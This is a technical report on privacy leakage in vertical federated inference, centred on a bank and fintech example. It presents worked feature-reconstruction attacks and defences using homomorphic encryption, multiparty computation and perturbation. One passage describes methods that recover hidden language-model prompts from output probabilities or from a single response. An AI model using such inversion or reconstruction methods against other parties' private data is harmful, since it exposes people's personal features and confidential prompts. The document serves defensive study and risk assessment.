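# Defences for federated inference: homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation and perturbation

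## How organisations make a joint prediction, and where private data can escape

In federated inference, separate owners make a joint prediction while keeping their own data or models. In its vertical form, several organisations hold different facts about the same people. Each computes a partial result from its own records, and the partial results are combined into one prediction without pooling the records. The numbers the organisations exchange can still reveal private data because they depend on those records. Cryptographic defences, in the form of homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation, hide the numbers while the computation runs. The other broad defence is perturbation, which changes the numbers before anyone else sees them, for example by rounding them or adding noise.

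*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example used throughout. A bank that knows an applicant's age and income must decide whether to approve a credit card application. A fintech company knows the same person's deposits and online shopping habits, which could make the bank's model more accurate. Only the bank has the labels, the record of which past applications deserved approval. Researchers call the bank the active party because it holds the labels, asks for the prediction and receives it. The fintech company is the passive party. It contributes only features (the individual facts that go into a model), and the bank pays it for them. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as pay-as-you-go, with a fee that depends on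 how many records the active party queries.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the two companies have already trained a joint model and a new application arrives. To confirm that their records refer to the same person, they first use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that shows each side which identifiers appear on both customer lists without exposing the rest of either list. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vertical Federated Learning* that the procedure still reveals the shared identifiers. The bank's request also contains the applicant's identifier, so the fintech company can guess that this person wants a card even if the features are encrypted.

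Each side then looks up its features and runs its own part of the model. In a linear model, that part is a weighted sum. For example, the bank might multiply age and income by the weights it learned in training, add the model's constant term and get 0.8, while the fintech company does the same with deposits and shopping and gets −0.3 (the numbers are invented). In a neural network, each part instead produces an embedding, a vector that condenses the features. These weighted sums and embeddings are both intermediate values.

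Both sides send their intermediate values to whoever combines them, often a third party called the coordinator. Yang (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, suggests using a government authority as the coordinator, or a secure enclave, which is an area that a processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Other designs, such as the one in *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019), have no coordinator, so the fintech company sends its value directly to the bank.

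For the linear model, combining means adding the two sums and passing the total through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability:

c = σ(0.8 − 0.3) = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622

For neural networks, *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (Fenaux, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that concatenates the embeddings and runs the last part of the model, the head, on them. The server can be a third party or one of the participants.

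Finally, the bank receives the confidence scores, the vector of class probabilities (here 0.622 for approval and 0.378 for refusal). Some systems send the scores more widely, and *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studies one in which every participant receives them.

### Why every party has to be online

In horizontal federated learning, by contrast, the organisations hold the same features for different people, as two banks with separate customers would. They train one shared model, and each receives a full copy. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) describes how each organisation then makes predictions by applying its copy to its own features, independently of the others. A bank can therefore score a new customer without sharing any information with anyone else.

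In the vertical setting, Yang notes that each party finishes training with only the parameters for its own features, so both must take part in every prediction. Even if the bank had the missing parameters, it could not predict alone, because it would still lack the applicant's deposit data. The fintech company therefore has to be available and respond quickly whenever the bank needs a prediction. Huang and colleagues give the example of card fraud detection, where the bank must approve or decline each transaction within a strict time limit and requests come in bursts during shopping festivals. Private data can also be exposed long after training ends, because every request sends out new values about a person.

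Liu and colleagues list methods that train a separate model for the active party to imitate the joint one, a technique known as knowledge distillation. The bank can then predict alone, but only from its own data.

*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a second sense, for separately owned, independently trained models that answer one query together. For example, a clinic might submit a patient's scan to three hospitals' models and get back one combined answer. Each of those models works on the whole input, whereas the bank and the fintech company each hold part of it. The paper reserves the name for systems in which only their rightful owners may see the input, the model parameters and the separate models' predictions in readable form. The basic vertical protocol in Liu and colleagues' survey would not qualify, because it sends intermediate values unencrypted.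 From here on, this report mainly covers the vertical case.

### Four places where data can escape

In the joint prediction that Yang described in 2019, both parties send their partial sums to a third party, who adds them. Yang wrote that these steps "still do not lead to information leakage". Luo and colleagues objected a year later that, however well cryptography protects the intermediate steps, the prediction must contain information about the private features because the parties compute it from them. The evidence has supported this objection. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022) reconstructed the passive party's features from confidence scores on several real-world datasets and concluded that cryptography alone does not solve the problem.

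The scores are one of four places where data can escape. The table shows who sees what if nobody colludes, nobody has encrypted or perturbed anything, and the coordinator completes the prediction itself.

| Escape point | With a coordinator | Without a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | The coordinator sees both parties' values; the bank sees only its own | The bank sees the fintech company's values directly |
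| Released scores | The coordinator and the bank see them; in some designs every party does | The bank computes them and sees them in full |
| Knowledge of the model | The coordinator holds the head, if there is one; the bank knows its own part, plus whatever the fintech company has shared | The bank holds the head and its own part, plus whatever the fintech company has shared |
| Repeated queries | The bank collects scores; the coordinator and the fintech company can both count requests | The bank collects scores and intermediate values; only the fintech company can check how often it asks |

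The coordinator protects intermediate values only if it runs the model's last layers itself. In the pipeline that Huang and colleagues describe, the coordinator joins the two embeddings and forwards them to the active party, whose top model makes the prediction. As the active party, the bank therefore sees the fintech company's embedding, just as it would without a coordinator.

How much an embedding reveals depends on what the attacker already knows. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, under the basic protocol, nobody can recover the private features exactly without prior knowledge of the data. This guarantee is narrow, because an approximate income can be as damaging as an exact one, and the bank will often know at least what the features are and their ranges. Fenaux and colleagues state that embeddings are not inherently private.

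The bank can use the released score to recover the number that the coordinator withheld. It receives 0.622 and inverts the logistic function to get ln(0.622/0.378), which is about 0.5. Subtracting its own sum of 0.8 leaves −0.3, the withheld number. This works for any two-party logistic model with two outcomes. Encrypting the computation would not prevent it, because the bank uses only its own sum and a score it was entitled to receive. With k > 2 classes, the same subtraction yields k − 1 numbers.

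One remedy is to give the bank only a yes or no. Luo and colleagues assume that this will not work in practice, because the active party needs the scores and the model to make correct decisions that it can explain. How far that holds depends on the decision. A bank that only approves or rejects applications needs less than one that sets credit limits by estimated risk.

To work out the applicant's deposits from −0.3, an attacker needs to know the fintech company's weights. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz, 2022) defines the two standard cases for a logistic model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows both parties' parameters and can use −0.3 to write an equation whose unknowns are the applicant's deposits and shopping. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only its own parameters.

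Researchers disagree about which assumption is realistic. Luo and colleagues expect the parties to release the trained model to one another so that each can check and interpret it. Jiang and colleagues reply that the passive party may refuse, to protect privacy and intellectual property. Whether the model is shared probably depends more on the parties' contract than on the system's architecture. Even the black-box attacker in Jiang and colleagues' work has the passive party's features for a small number of people, which it might get by colluding with those people. It uses these features to build a stand-in for the part of the model it cannot see.

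**Repeated queries.** Asking about many people lets the bank learn patterns, and one of Luo and colleagues' attacks uses predictions accumulated this way. Heavy querying need not look suspicious, because it is normal in a business that charges per record. Rassouli and colleagues prove that, for logistic models where the passive party holds a single feature, an attacker who knows only the signs of the parameters can recover that feature perfectly, given enough predictions. The risk may extend beyond the people in the queries, and *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) deals with an active party that tries to reconstruct features for records whose scores it has not yet seen.

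If the bank asks about the same person twice, it gets the same score and learns nothing new, provided the features have not changed and nobody adds noise. But if the coordinator adds fresh noise to each answer, the bank can compare the answers to reduce the noise. Madabushi and colleagues prove this about their own defence and recommend limiting queries.

### Input privacy and output privacy

A system has input privacy if its participants learn no more than they would if a perfectly trustworthy person collected the features from both companies, worked out the score, gave it to the bank and forgot everything else. It has output privacy to the extent that the score itself, even when worked out by such a person, reveals little about the features behind it.

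The terms "input privacy" and "output privacy" come from work on training. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses input privacy to mean protecting the model updates that participants send, and output privacy to mean protecting the training data from anyone who has the finished model. CDEI, the British government's data ethics centre, wrote the post as part of a series with the US standards institute NIST. A later post in the series, *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024), says that a complete system must combine input and output privacy. At prediction time, the private inputs are the features of the person the bank is scoring, and the output is the vector of scores.

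The distinction also explains Yang's confidence in 2019. That paper defines a protocol as secure if an attacker learns nothing about the other party's data "beyond what is revealed by the input and output". A protocol can fully meet this definition and still let the bank work out −0.3 from its score. When vendors call a system "provably secure", they usually mean input privacy, so a buyer has to ask about output privacy separately.

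### What the attacker is allowed to do

Every security claim rests on assumptions about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party, also known as honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol. Most research on vertical prediction assumes semi-honest parties. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is reasonable for servers run by separate organisations, because the legal and reputational consequences of cheating outweigh the gain.

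That is plausible for a bank under close supervision, but less so for a small data supplier whose income depends on the number of queries. Huang and colleagues show that a malicious passive party can alter its data and model to mislead the bank, and that existing detection methods largely miss it. Hiding the features does not prevent this, because a secure protocol computes the score correctly from whatever deposits the fintech company enters, even if they are false.

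Collusion means that parties share what they have seen. Luo and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which all parties but one collude against the last. With two companies and a coordinator, the main risk to the passive party is that the coordinator colludes with the bank, which leaves the bank in the same position as if there were no coordinator. Yang assumes that this does not happen. Madabushi and colleagues assume the same, and state that their defence gives no protection if it does, because the coordinator adds the noise. Jin and colleagues split the coordinator's role among three servers and assume that an attacker controls at most one.

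Researchers usually measure an attack's success by reconstruction error, the mean squared error (MSE) between the attacker's guess and the true features. A low error means the guess is close and privacy is poor. The measure is easy to interpret, but *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* acknowledges that it is not a formal definition of privacy. The error is averaged over only the attacks and records tested, so a stronger attack may achieve a lower one.

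### The defences in outline

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. These schemes can all add encrypted numbers, and some can also multiply them. The fintech company could encrypt its −0.3, the coordinator could add it to the bank's encrypted 0.8, and only the holder of the key could read the total. Private data could not then escape through the coordinator, provided that it does not hold the key. Seo and colleagues note that HE has a reputation for requiring a lot of computation with deep neural networks.

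Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs. Jin and colleagues name two guarantees: the output is correct, and nobody learns anything beyond it. The bank and the fintech company could run such a protocol between themselves, or split their data among several servers that run it for them. Like HE, MPC provides input privacy, but it does not limit how much the output reveals.

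Perturbation means changing a value before sharing it, by rounding, noise, compression or another transformation. A coordinator can perturb the scores, and the passive party can perturb its own intermediate values. Without a coordinator or cryptography, the bank computes the scores itself, so only the second option remains. Unlike encryption, perturbation can reduce what the output reveals, but it gives the recipient a less exact number, and the protection may be supported by experiments with known attacks instead of a proof.

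Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that some forms of perturbation satisfy. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection, which holds whatever else the attacker knows. Adding noise provides DP only if the designer matches the amount of noise to the most that one record could change the result. CDEI calls DP the most comprehensive approach to output privacy, but it is referring to trained models, where each person is one among many. A prediction concerns one person, and the bank would have little use for a score that barely moved when that person's entire record changed. Anyone who applies DP at prediction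 time must therefore decide which changes to hide and how much accuracy to give up.

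## What the released prediction reveals about the hidden inputs

Luo and colleagues designed an attacker to measure what a system still leaks when the cryptography works perfectly and the bank sees the confidence scores but none of the computation behind them. Like the bank, the attacker has the scores, the bank's own features and the trained model. It also knows the names, types and ranges of the fintech company's features, but not their values or how those values are distributed.

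Stronger encryption of the computation cannot stop such an attacker, who uses only the released scores and what the bank already holds. Jiang and colleagues tested one cryptographic tool, private set intersection, by training models in a framework that uses it to match records. Their attack still worked because the bank knows which score belongs to which applicant.

Cryptography can also keep the fintech company's weights secret from the bank. This makes an attack harder, though some attacks still work.

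### Recovering features by solving equations

For a logistic model, the bank can calculate the fintech company's weighted sum from the score. If it also knows the weights, it may be able to recover the features.

Suppose the fintech company contributes one feature, deposits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model gives it a weight of 2. The bank's own contribution, including the constant term, is 0.4, and the released score is 0.731. The bank can then write:

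σ(0.4 + 2x) = 0.731

0.4 + 2x = ln(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1.0

x = (1.0 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3

If the scale runs from $0 to $100,000, the applicant has $30,000 on deposit. The bank needed one score and a calculator.

With more than two classes, the model computes a separate weighted sum z for each class and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

v_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_c))

Here v_k is the score for class k, and c is the number of classes. The bank cannot recover the sums themselves, because adding the same constant to all of them would leave the scores unchanged. But the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when the bank subtracts the logarithm of one score from that of another:

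ln v_k − ln v_(k+1) = z_k − z_(k+1)

The bank knows its own part of each difference and can subtract it, which leaves a linear equation in the fintech company's features. With c classes there are c − 1 such equations, so the bank can solve exactly for up to c − 1 unknown features if the equations are independent.

Luo and colleagues work through a case with three classes and two hidden features. The applicant is 25, has an income of 2,000, deposits of 8,000 and a shopping count of 3. The model releases the scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After the bank removes its own contribution, two equations are left:

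0.0003 × deposits + 0.01 × shopping = 2.434

−0.0002 × deposits + 0.03 × shopping = −1.511

The solution is deposits of 8,011.8 and a shopping count of 3.046, with small errors because the calculation uses numbers cut to three decimals.

The attack did just as well on real data. Luo and colleagues used four public datasets with between 20 and 59 features. One of them, Drive, has 48 features measured from electric drive signals, which a model sorts into 11 conditions. When the passive party held 10 of those features, the attacker recovered all 10 with zero error. The error was also zero on the other datasets whenever at most c − 1 features were hidden.

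A model that only approves or refuses applications has two classes, so this method can recover only one hidden feature exactly. Luo and colleagues recommend that the parties make this comparison before they collaborate.

Collecting more predictions does not improve the attack. Rassouli and colleagues point out that each new applicant adds new unknowns as well as new equations.

### When there are more unknowns than equations

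A passive party will often hold more features than the model has classes. Suppose the fintech company supplies both deposits and shopping, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and 1. If its weighted sum is 0.6, the bank has a single equation:

2 × deposits + shopping = 0.6

Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy the equation, but neither feature can be negative, so deposits must be at most 0.3 and shopping at most 0.6. The bank can therefore rule out 70% of the deposit range without guessing.

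To choose one answer, Luo and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, a matrix operation that returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Here it gives deposits of 0.24 and shopping of 0.12. Because the method tends to return small values, its estimates are poor when the true values are large. With more features, it can also return values outside the permitted range.

Rassouli and colleagues propose guessing the Chebyshev centre of the set of possible answers, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set. This guess minimises the largest possible error. In the example, the possible answers form a line segment from (0, 0.6) to (0.3, 0), with deposits listed first, and its centre is (0.15, 0.30). The true answer is at most 0.34 away from this point, compared with at most 0.54 from the pseudo-inverse guess.

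The work needed to find the exact centre grows exponentially with the number of features, so Rassouli and colleagues use two approximations. RCC1 replaces the problem with an easier one that standard optimisation software can solve. RCC2 picks the permitted answer closest to the point where every feature is ½, which in the example is (0.14, 0.32). Rassouli and colleagues prove that RCC2's mean squared error is never higher than the error from ignoring the scores and guessing ½ for every feature.

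The other attacks have no such guarantee, and many fail this simple test. Luo and colleagues compared their attacks with random guessing, as did Jiang and colleagues. But if features run from 0 to 1, the error of uniform random guesses is 1/12 (about 0.083) higher than that of a constant guess of ½. When Rassouli and colleagues added the constant guess to the comparison, it beat both equation solving and Jiang and colleagues' attack in most cases on three of four datasets. An attack can therefore beat random guessing without learning anything from the scores. This objection does not apply to exact recovery, where the error is zero.

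The fintech company can also calculate its exposure to equation solving in advance. Rassouli and colleagues show that the expected error per feature is

MSE = Tr((I − A⁺A)K)/d

where d is the number of hidden features and A contains the differences between the company's weights for neighbouring classes. A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, I is the identity matrix, K is the average of xxᵀ over the company's records x, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A⁺A picks out the combinations of features that the scores determine, so the formula measures how much is left undetermined. The company needs only its own weights and data to compute it. Even before training, it can get upper and lower bounds from the eigenvalues of K, if it assumes that the equations will be independent.

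### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of threshold tests, such as whether age is above 30, until it reaches a final class. Luo and colleagues consider trees that release only this class. An attacker then has no graded scores to turn into equations, but the class can still expose a hidden feature.

In their path restriction attack, the bank uses its knowledge of the tree to discard every path that conflicts with its own features or ends in a different class from the one it received. If several paths remain, it picks one at random. In their example, the tree has five paths. Only two are consistent with the applicant's age of 25 and income of 2,000, and only one of those ends in the predicted class. That path passes through the branch for deposits above 5,000, so the bank learns that the applicant has more than 5,000 on deposit.

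The attack recovers a range instead of an exact value. It also shows that releasing only a yes or no is not always safe, because a bank that knows the tree can learn something about the hidden inputs from that answer.

Luo and colleagues measured how often the attacker put a hidden feature on the correct side of a threshold. On most datasets, the attacker did worse as the passive party held more features, because more paths through the tree remained possible. On the Drive dataset, the attacker's success held steady or rose slightly. Luo and colleagues explain that Drive has 11 classes, so only a few paths lead to each one, and that the tree may never use some of the hidden features.

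These results assume that the bank submits true information about each applicant. A dishonest bank could resubmit the same applicant with a different age, which would send the request down another branch and might test another deposit threshold. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack, designed for networks of connected devices, in which the attacker can submit any input.

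### Neural networks and random forests

Neural networks pass their inputs through nonlinear layers, so the scores no longer give simple linear equations. Random forests combine the votes of many trees, so an attacker who learns that 40 of 100 trees voted for one class does not know which 40. There are about 10^28 possible combinations.

Luo and colleagues designed the generative regression network attack for these models. The bank trains a network, called the generator, to guess the missing features. For each past applicant, the generator takes the bank's features and some random numbers, and guesses the values for deposits and shopping. The bank runs the joint model on its real features and these guesses, compares the result with the score it received, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.

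Suppose the real score for a 25-year-old was 0.7, and the generator's guesses produce a score of 0.5. The bank adjusts the generator and tries again, over many applicants and many rounds. In symbols, it minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_act, G(x_act, r)), v) + Ω(G)

where n is the number of predictions, f is the joint model, G is the generator, x_act is the bank's features, r is the random input and v is the real score. The function ℓ measures the gap between the two scores, and Ω penalises guesses that vary too widely. The generator never receives a true deposit figure. It improves only by making guesses that reproduce the scores.

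The attack requires calculating how a small change in a guess would change the score, which is impossible with a random forest. The bank therefore trains a neural network to imitate the forest on made-up inputs, then runs the attack on that network. With 10% of the features hidden, the attack placed more than 80% of the tested feature values on the correct side of the forest's thresholds in two datasets, Drive and Bank (records from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaign).

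Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which mattered. They used a logistic model on the Bank dataset, with 40% of the features hidden.

| Version of the attack | Reconstruction error (MSE) |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.1216 |
| Without the penalty on widely varying guesses | 0.1474 |
| Without random inputs | 0.1514 |
| Without the attacker's own features | 0.1705 |
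| Random guessing | 0.2459 |
| Without the generator, fitting the missing values directly | 0.2862 |

The complete attack has half the error of random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline. If the random guesses were uniform, a constant guess of ½ would have had an error of about 0.163. The complete attack beats that, but the version without the attacker's own features does not. The complete attack's error of 0.1216 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, it gives the bank only a rough estimate, whereas equation solving recovers the inputs exactly when there are enough classes.

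The error for individual features can differ greatly from the average. Features that correlate strongly with the bank's own features and with the scores were easier to recover, while most weakly correlated ones were hard to recover. If a feature barely affects the prediction, many different values fit the same score. In the running example, Luo and colleagues expect the bank to trust its guess about deposits more than its guess about shopping, because deposits are more closely related to income. A passive party testing its own exposure should therefore check the error for each feature, since an average that suggests low risk can include a sensitive feature that is easy to recover.

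The generator's error also generally fell as the number of predictions rose, when Luo and colleagues trained it on 10%, 30% and 50% of the records in four datasets. A bank could collect predictions over weeks or months of ordinary business, as long as the joint model stays the same.

### Attacking a single prediction

Jiang and colleagues designed a gradient-based inversion attack to avoid this wait. The bank starts by setting all the missing features to zero and running the joint model. It compares the resulting score with the real one, calculates which small changes to the missing features would bring the two closer, applies them, and repeats until the scores nearly match. Because the search runs separately for each applicant, the bank can attack the first prediction it receives.

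On logistic models, the gradient search recovers everything exactly under the same condition as equation solving. When there were more unknowns than that condition allows, its error was usually lower than that of equation solving. With the passive party holding 90% of the features, the error was two to three times lower on Drive and on Satellite, a dataset for classifying land from satellite images. Rassouli and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the gradient search staying between 0 and 1, whereas equation solving can return values outside that range. Cutting off those values would have been enough to make equation solving more accurate.

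On neural networks with two hidden layers, the error was close to zero when the passive party held at most 10% of the features, and it rose as that share grew. It was consistently lower than the generative attack's error. However, Jiang and colleagues gave both attacks 100 predictions in this comparison, and they note that the generative attack typically needs more than 1,000. The difference might be smaller for a bank with a long record of predictions.

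It is unclear whether a more complex model protects the passive party. Jiang and colleagues found that each extra hidden layer made their attack less accurate. But Luo and colleagues found that their generative attack worked better on neural networks than on logistic models or random forests, perhaps because a more complicated model leaves fewer inputs that fit a given score. Luo and colleagues also used much larger networks, with layers of 600, 300 and 100 neurons, whereas Jiang and colleagues used layers of eight.

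### Attacking without the passive party's weights

All the attacks so far require the fintech company's part of the model. If the company keeps it secret, the bank can use a stand-in, called a shadow model, as Jiang and colleagues propose. The bank adjusts the shadow model until it produces the right scores for a few people whose hidden features the bank already knows, perhaps its own employees. It then uses the shadow model in place of the real one to try to infer everyone else's hidden features.

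In a logistic model with k classes and d hidden features, the bank has to find d × k weights. Each known person supplies k scores, so about d people should be enough to find them all. In the test, a quarter of that number already gave satisfactory results. This was fewer than ten people on both datasets, Bank and Robot (sensor readings from a robot moving around a room).

For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues estimate the number by dividing the number of unknown parameters by the number of classes. Again, a quarter of the estimate was enough to get results close to those with the real weights. For Satellite and Drive, this was fewer than 25 people.

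The figure of 25 applies to very small networks. By the same formula, a passive-party network with 48 inputs, layers of 600, 300 and 100 neurons and 11 classes has about 241,000 parameters, so the attack would need about 22,000 known people. Even a quarter of that is over 5,000. Secret weights therefore protect a large network much better than a small one, at least against this attack.

The bank does not need to know the exact structure of the hidden network. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, shadow models with one or two hidden layers worked about equally well against a real model with two hidden layers. A logistic model was too simple to imitate the network well, and a shadow model with three hidden layers had too many parameters to fit from the few known records. The attack kept some accuracy even when the known records contained random values unrelated to real people. The bank still needs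 the fintech company's system to process those records, and the company might notice.

The attack by Rassouli and colleagues on a logistic model with a single hidden feature needs no known records. The bank removes its own contribution from each score, leaving wx + b, where x is the hidden feature and the bank knows neither w nor b. Among many applicants, one will probably have x close to 1 and another x close to 0. If the bank knows that w and b are both positive, it assigns 1 to the applicant with the highest result and 0 to the one with the lowest, and places everyone else in between.

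In a test on one feature of the Bank dataset, the rate of change in employment, the method's error approached zero as the number of predictions rose to 100. The method depends on the feature's values covering their full stated range. If the bank does not know the signs of w and b, it may be unable to tell x from 1 − x, and could mistake the richest applicants for the poorest.

### Larger datasets and larger models

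Most of this evidence comes from datasets with a few dozen features, small models and attackers who follow the protocol. Jiang and colleagues caution that their results do not mean privacy in vertical systems is completely defeated, and that the harm depends on what the recovered features mean. They also expect that convolutional layers, common in image models, could make reconstruction harder.

Madabushi and colleagues have since run the generative and gradient-based attacks on images. They report that, without any defence, the generative attack can recover the hidden data almost perfectly, but their results do not clearly support this. At the setting they call 25% attack strength, the error was 0.062 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.131 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). At 50% strength, the MNIST error was 0.103. MNIST images are mostly black, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, always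 guessing an all-black image would give an error of about 0.11.

The result for CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, is more worrying but less consistent. The error was only 0.012 at 50% strength, which would fit the theory because 100 scores contain far more information than two. But it was 0.140 at 25% strength, and no other dataset showed such a large change between the two settings.

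Adding participants did not make the data much safer. In Madabushi and colleagues' tests of the gradient-based attack on MNIST, the error without a defence mostly stayed between 0.08 and 0.11, whether there were 5 participants or 25. Every participant received the same scores, and so had the same information to use in an attack.

Language models can give attackers much larger outputs to work with. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are confidence scores in which each token is a class, and there are tens of thousands of classes or more. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used them to recover hidden prompts.

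The method first subtracts logarithms, as equation solving does, to recover the model's final internal vector up to an unknown linear transformation. If that vector has D numbers, the attacker needs only D + 1 of the probabilities. A second model, trained on about two million known prompts, then turns a series of these vectors back into text.

When the test prompts resembled the training data, the method recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, word for word. For requests to write code, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It recovered only 13% of a set of conversational prompts, and 33% of the prompts to the newer Llama 3 Instruct. The method recovered more prompts when it used more of the model's output. A version that used the probabilities for only one token recovered 24% of the prompts in the first test, compared with 51%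 for the full version.

This setting differs from vertical inference in two ways. The attacker knows none of the input, whereas the bank knows its own half. However, the attacker can generate plenty of training data by running the language model on its own prompts, which a bank without the fintech company's weights cannot do. The percentages therefore do not carry over to credit scoring, but they show that a large model does not necessarily hide its input.

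Withholding the probabilities may not be enough either. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct prompts from a single text response. They train a model on reversed text from the target model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Many prompts can lead to similar responses, so the method may return a different prompt from the original, and it can produce several candidates.

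*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers the problem in a form of distributed inference where several participants run a language model in sequence. The attacker is the last participant, who tries to recover the user's prompt from the single output they see.

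## Computing the prediction under homomorphic encryption

The encryption scheme limits how much of a joint prediction can run on ciphertexts (encrypted values). A linear model only needs a scheme that can add. Neural networks also need multiplication. The usual scheme for them, CKKS, leaves a small error in every result, and that error can expose the secret key.

### Adding encrypted numbers

Vertical systems usually use an additive scheme such as Paillier, according to *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Anyone with the public key can encrypt numbers and add encrypted ones, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt them.

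Paillier's public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m, the sender picks a random number r and computes

c = (1 + n)^m · r^n mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n². With the primes 3 and 5, n is 15 and n² is 225. Encrypting 2 with r = 2 gives 158, and encrypting 3 with r = 4 gives 154. Because r is random, the same message has many possible ciphertexts, so an observer cannot encrypt every likely value and look for a match.

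Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages inside them. Here 158 × 154 = 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 225.

To decrypt 32, the key holder needs λ, the least common multiple of the two primes after subtracting 1 from each. For 3 and 5, that is the least common multiple of 2 and 4, which is 4. Raising the ciphertext to the power λ cancels the random factors, and 32⁴ leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by n², or 225. The key holder subtracts 1 and divides by n, which gives 75/15 = 5. This is λ times the message, modulo 15. Multiplying by 4 removes λ, because 4 × 4 = 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. The result is 20, which is 5 modulo 15, the sum of 2 and 3. Anyone who can factor n can find λ, so real keys use an n with more than 600 digits.

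The bank's partial sum was 0.8 and the fintech company's was −0.3. Paillier works on whole numbers, so both companies multiply by 10 and get 8 and −3. Modulo 15, −3 is the same as 12. With the same random factors as before, the ciphertexts are 203 and 19. Their product modulo 225 is again 32, which decrypts to 5. Dividing by 10 gives the total of 0.5, and the logistic function turns it into the score of 0.622.

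What each party can learn depends on who holds the key. If the bank holds it, the fintech company cannot send the bank the ciphertext 19, because the bank would decrypt it and read −3. A coordinator without the key can instead multiply the two ciphertexts and give the bank only the product. In other systems the coordinator has the key, and Liu and colleagues note that a third party often handles both encryption and decryption. The bank then sends its ciphertext to the fintech company, which multiplies it by its own and sends the product to the coordinator. The coordinator cannot see either partial sum, but it sees the total, and therefore the score.

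Paillier can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one. Raising 158 to the third power leaves 62, which decrypts to 6, or 3 × 2. A party that knows the weights can therefore compute a weighted sum of someone else's encrypted features. But Paillier cannot multiply two encrypted numbers, so it cannot hide both the weights and the features from the same party. It also cannot apply nonlinear functions, such as those between the layers of a neural network.

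### Multiplication, and the limits of CKKS

*Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a scheme that adds and multiplies encrypted real numbers. The scheme, called CKKS after its four inventors, gives approximate results, as ordinary computer arithmetic does.

A much-simplified version shows where the error comes from. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the message is 0.5. The sender multiplies the message by a scale of 1,000 to get 500, then picks a random number, say 412, and a small random error, say 2. The second half of the ciphertext is

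412 × 7 + 500 + 2 = 3,386

and the full ciphertext is the pair (412, 3,386). The key holder subtracts 412 × 7 from 3,386 and gets 502, or 0.502 after removing the scale. CKKS leaves the error in, because it affects only the last digits. In the real scheme, polynomials with thousands of coefficients replace these numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a large number. There is also a public key for encrypting. Without the error, an attacker could find the key with ordinary algebra.

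A CKKS ciphertext can hold many numbers in separate slots. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference with long inputs, gives the capacity as half the degree of the polynomials, so a degree of 8,192 provides 4,096 slots. Each addition or multiplication acts on every slot. To compute a weighted sum, a server multiplies the slots by the weights, then repeatedly rotates the slots and adds the rotated copy to the original until the products are summed. Rotation needs extra public keys, which the key holder generates in advance.

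The server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row on a ciphertext. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 at a scale of 1,000 gives 500 × 500 = 250,000, which is 0.25 at a scale of 1,000,000. The server then divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale, a step called rescaling. In CKKS, the large modulus is a product of primes, and as *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) explains, each rescaling removes one of them. Once the primes run out, the server cannot multiply again. A procedure called bootstrapping can restore the ciphertext, but it is slow and adds more error. *FESC* avoids bootstrapping by fixing in advance how many multiplications in a row the computation will need.

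With only addition and multiplication, the server can evaluate polynomials but not functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers substitute a polynomial. Between −1 and 1, the best quadratic by least squares is about

0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²

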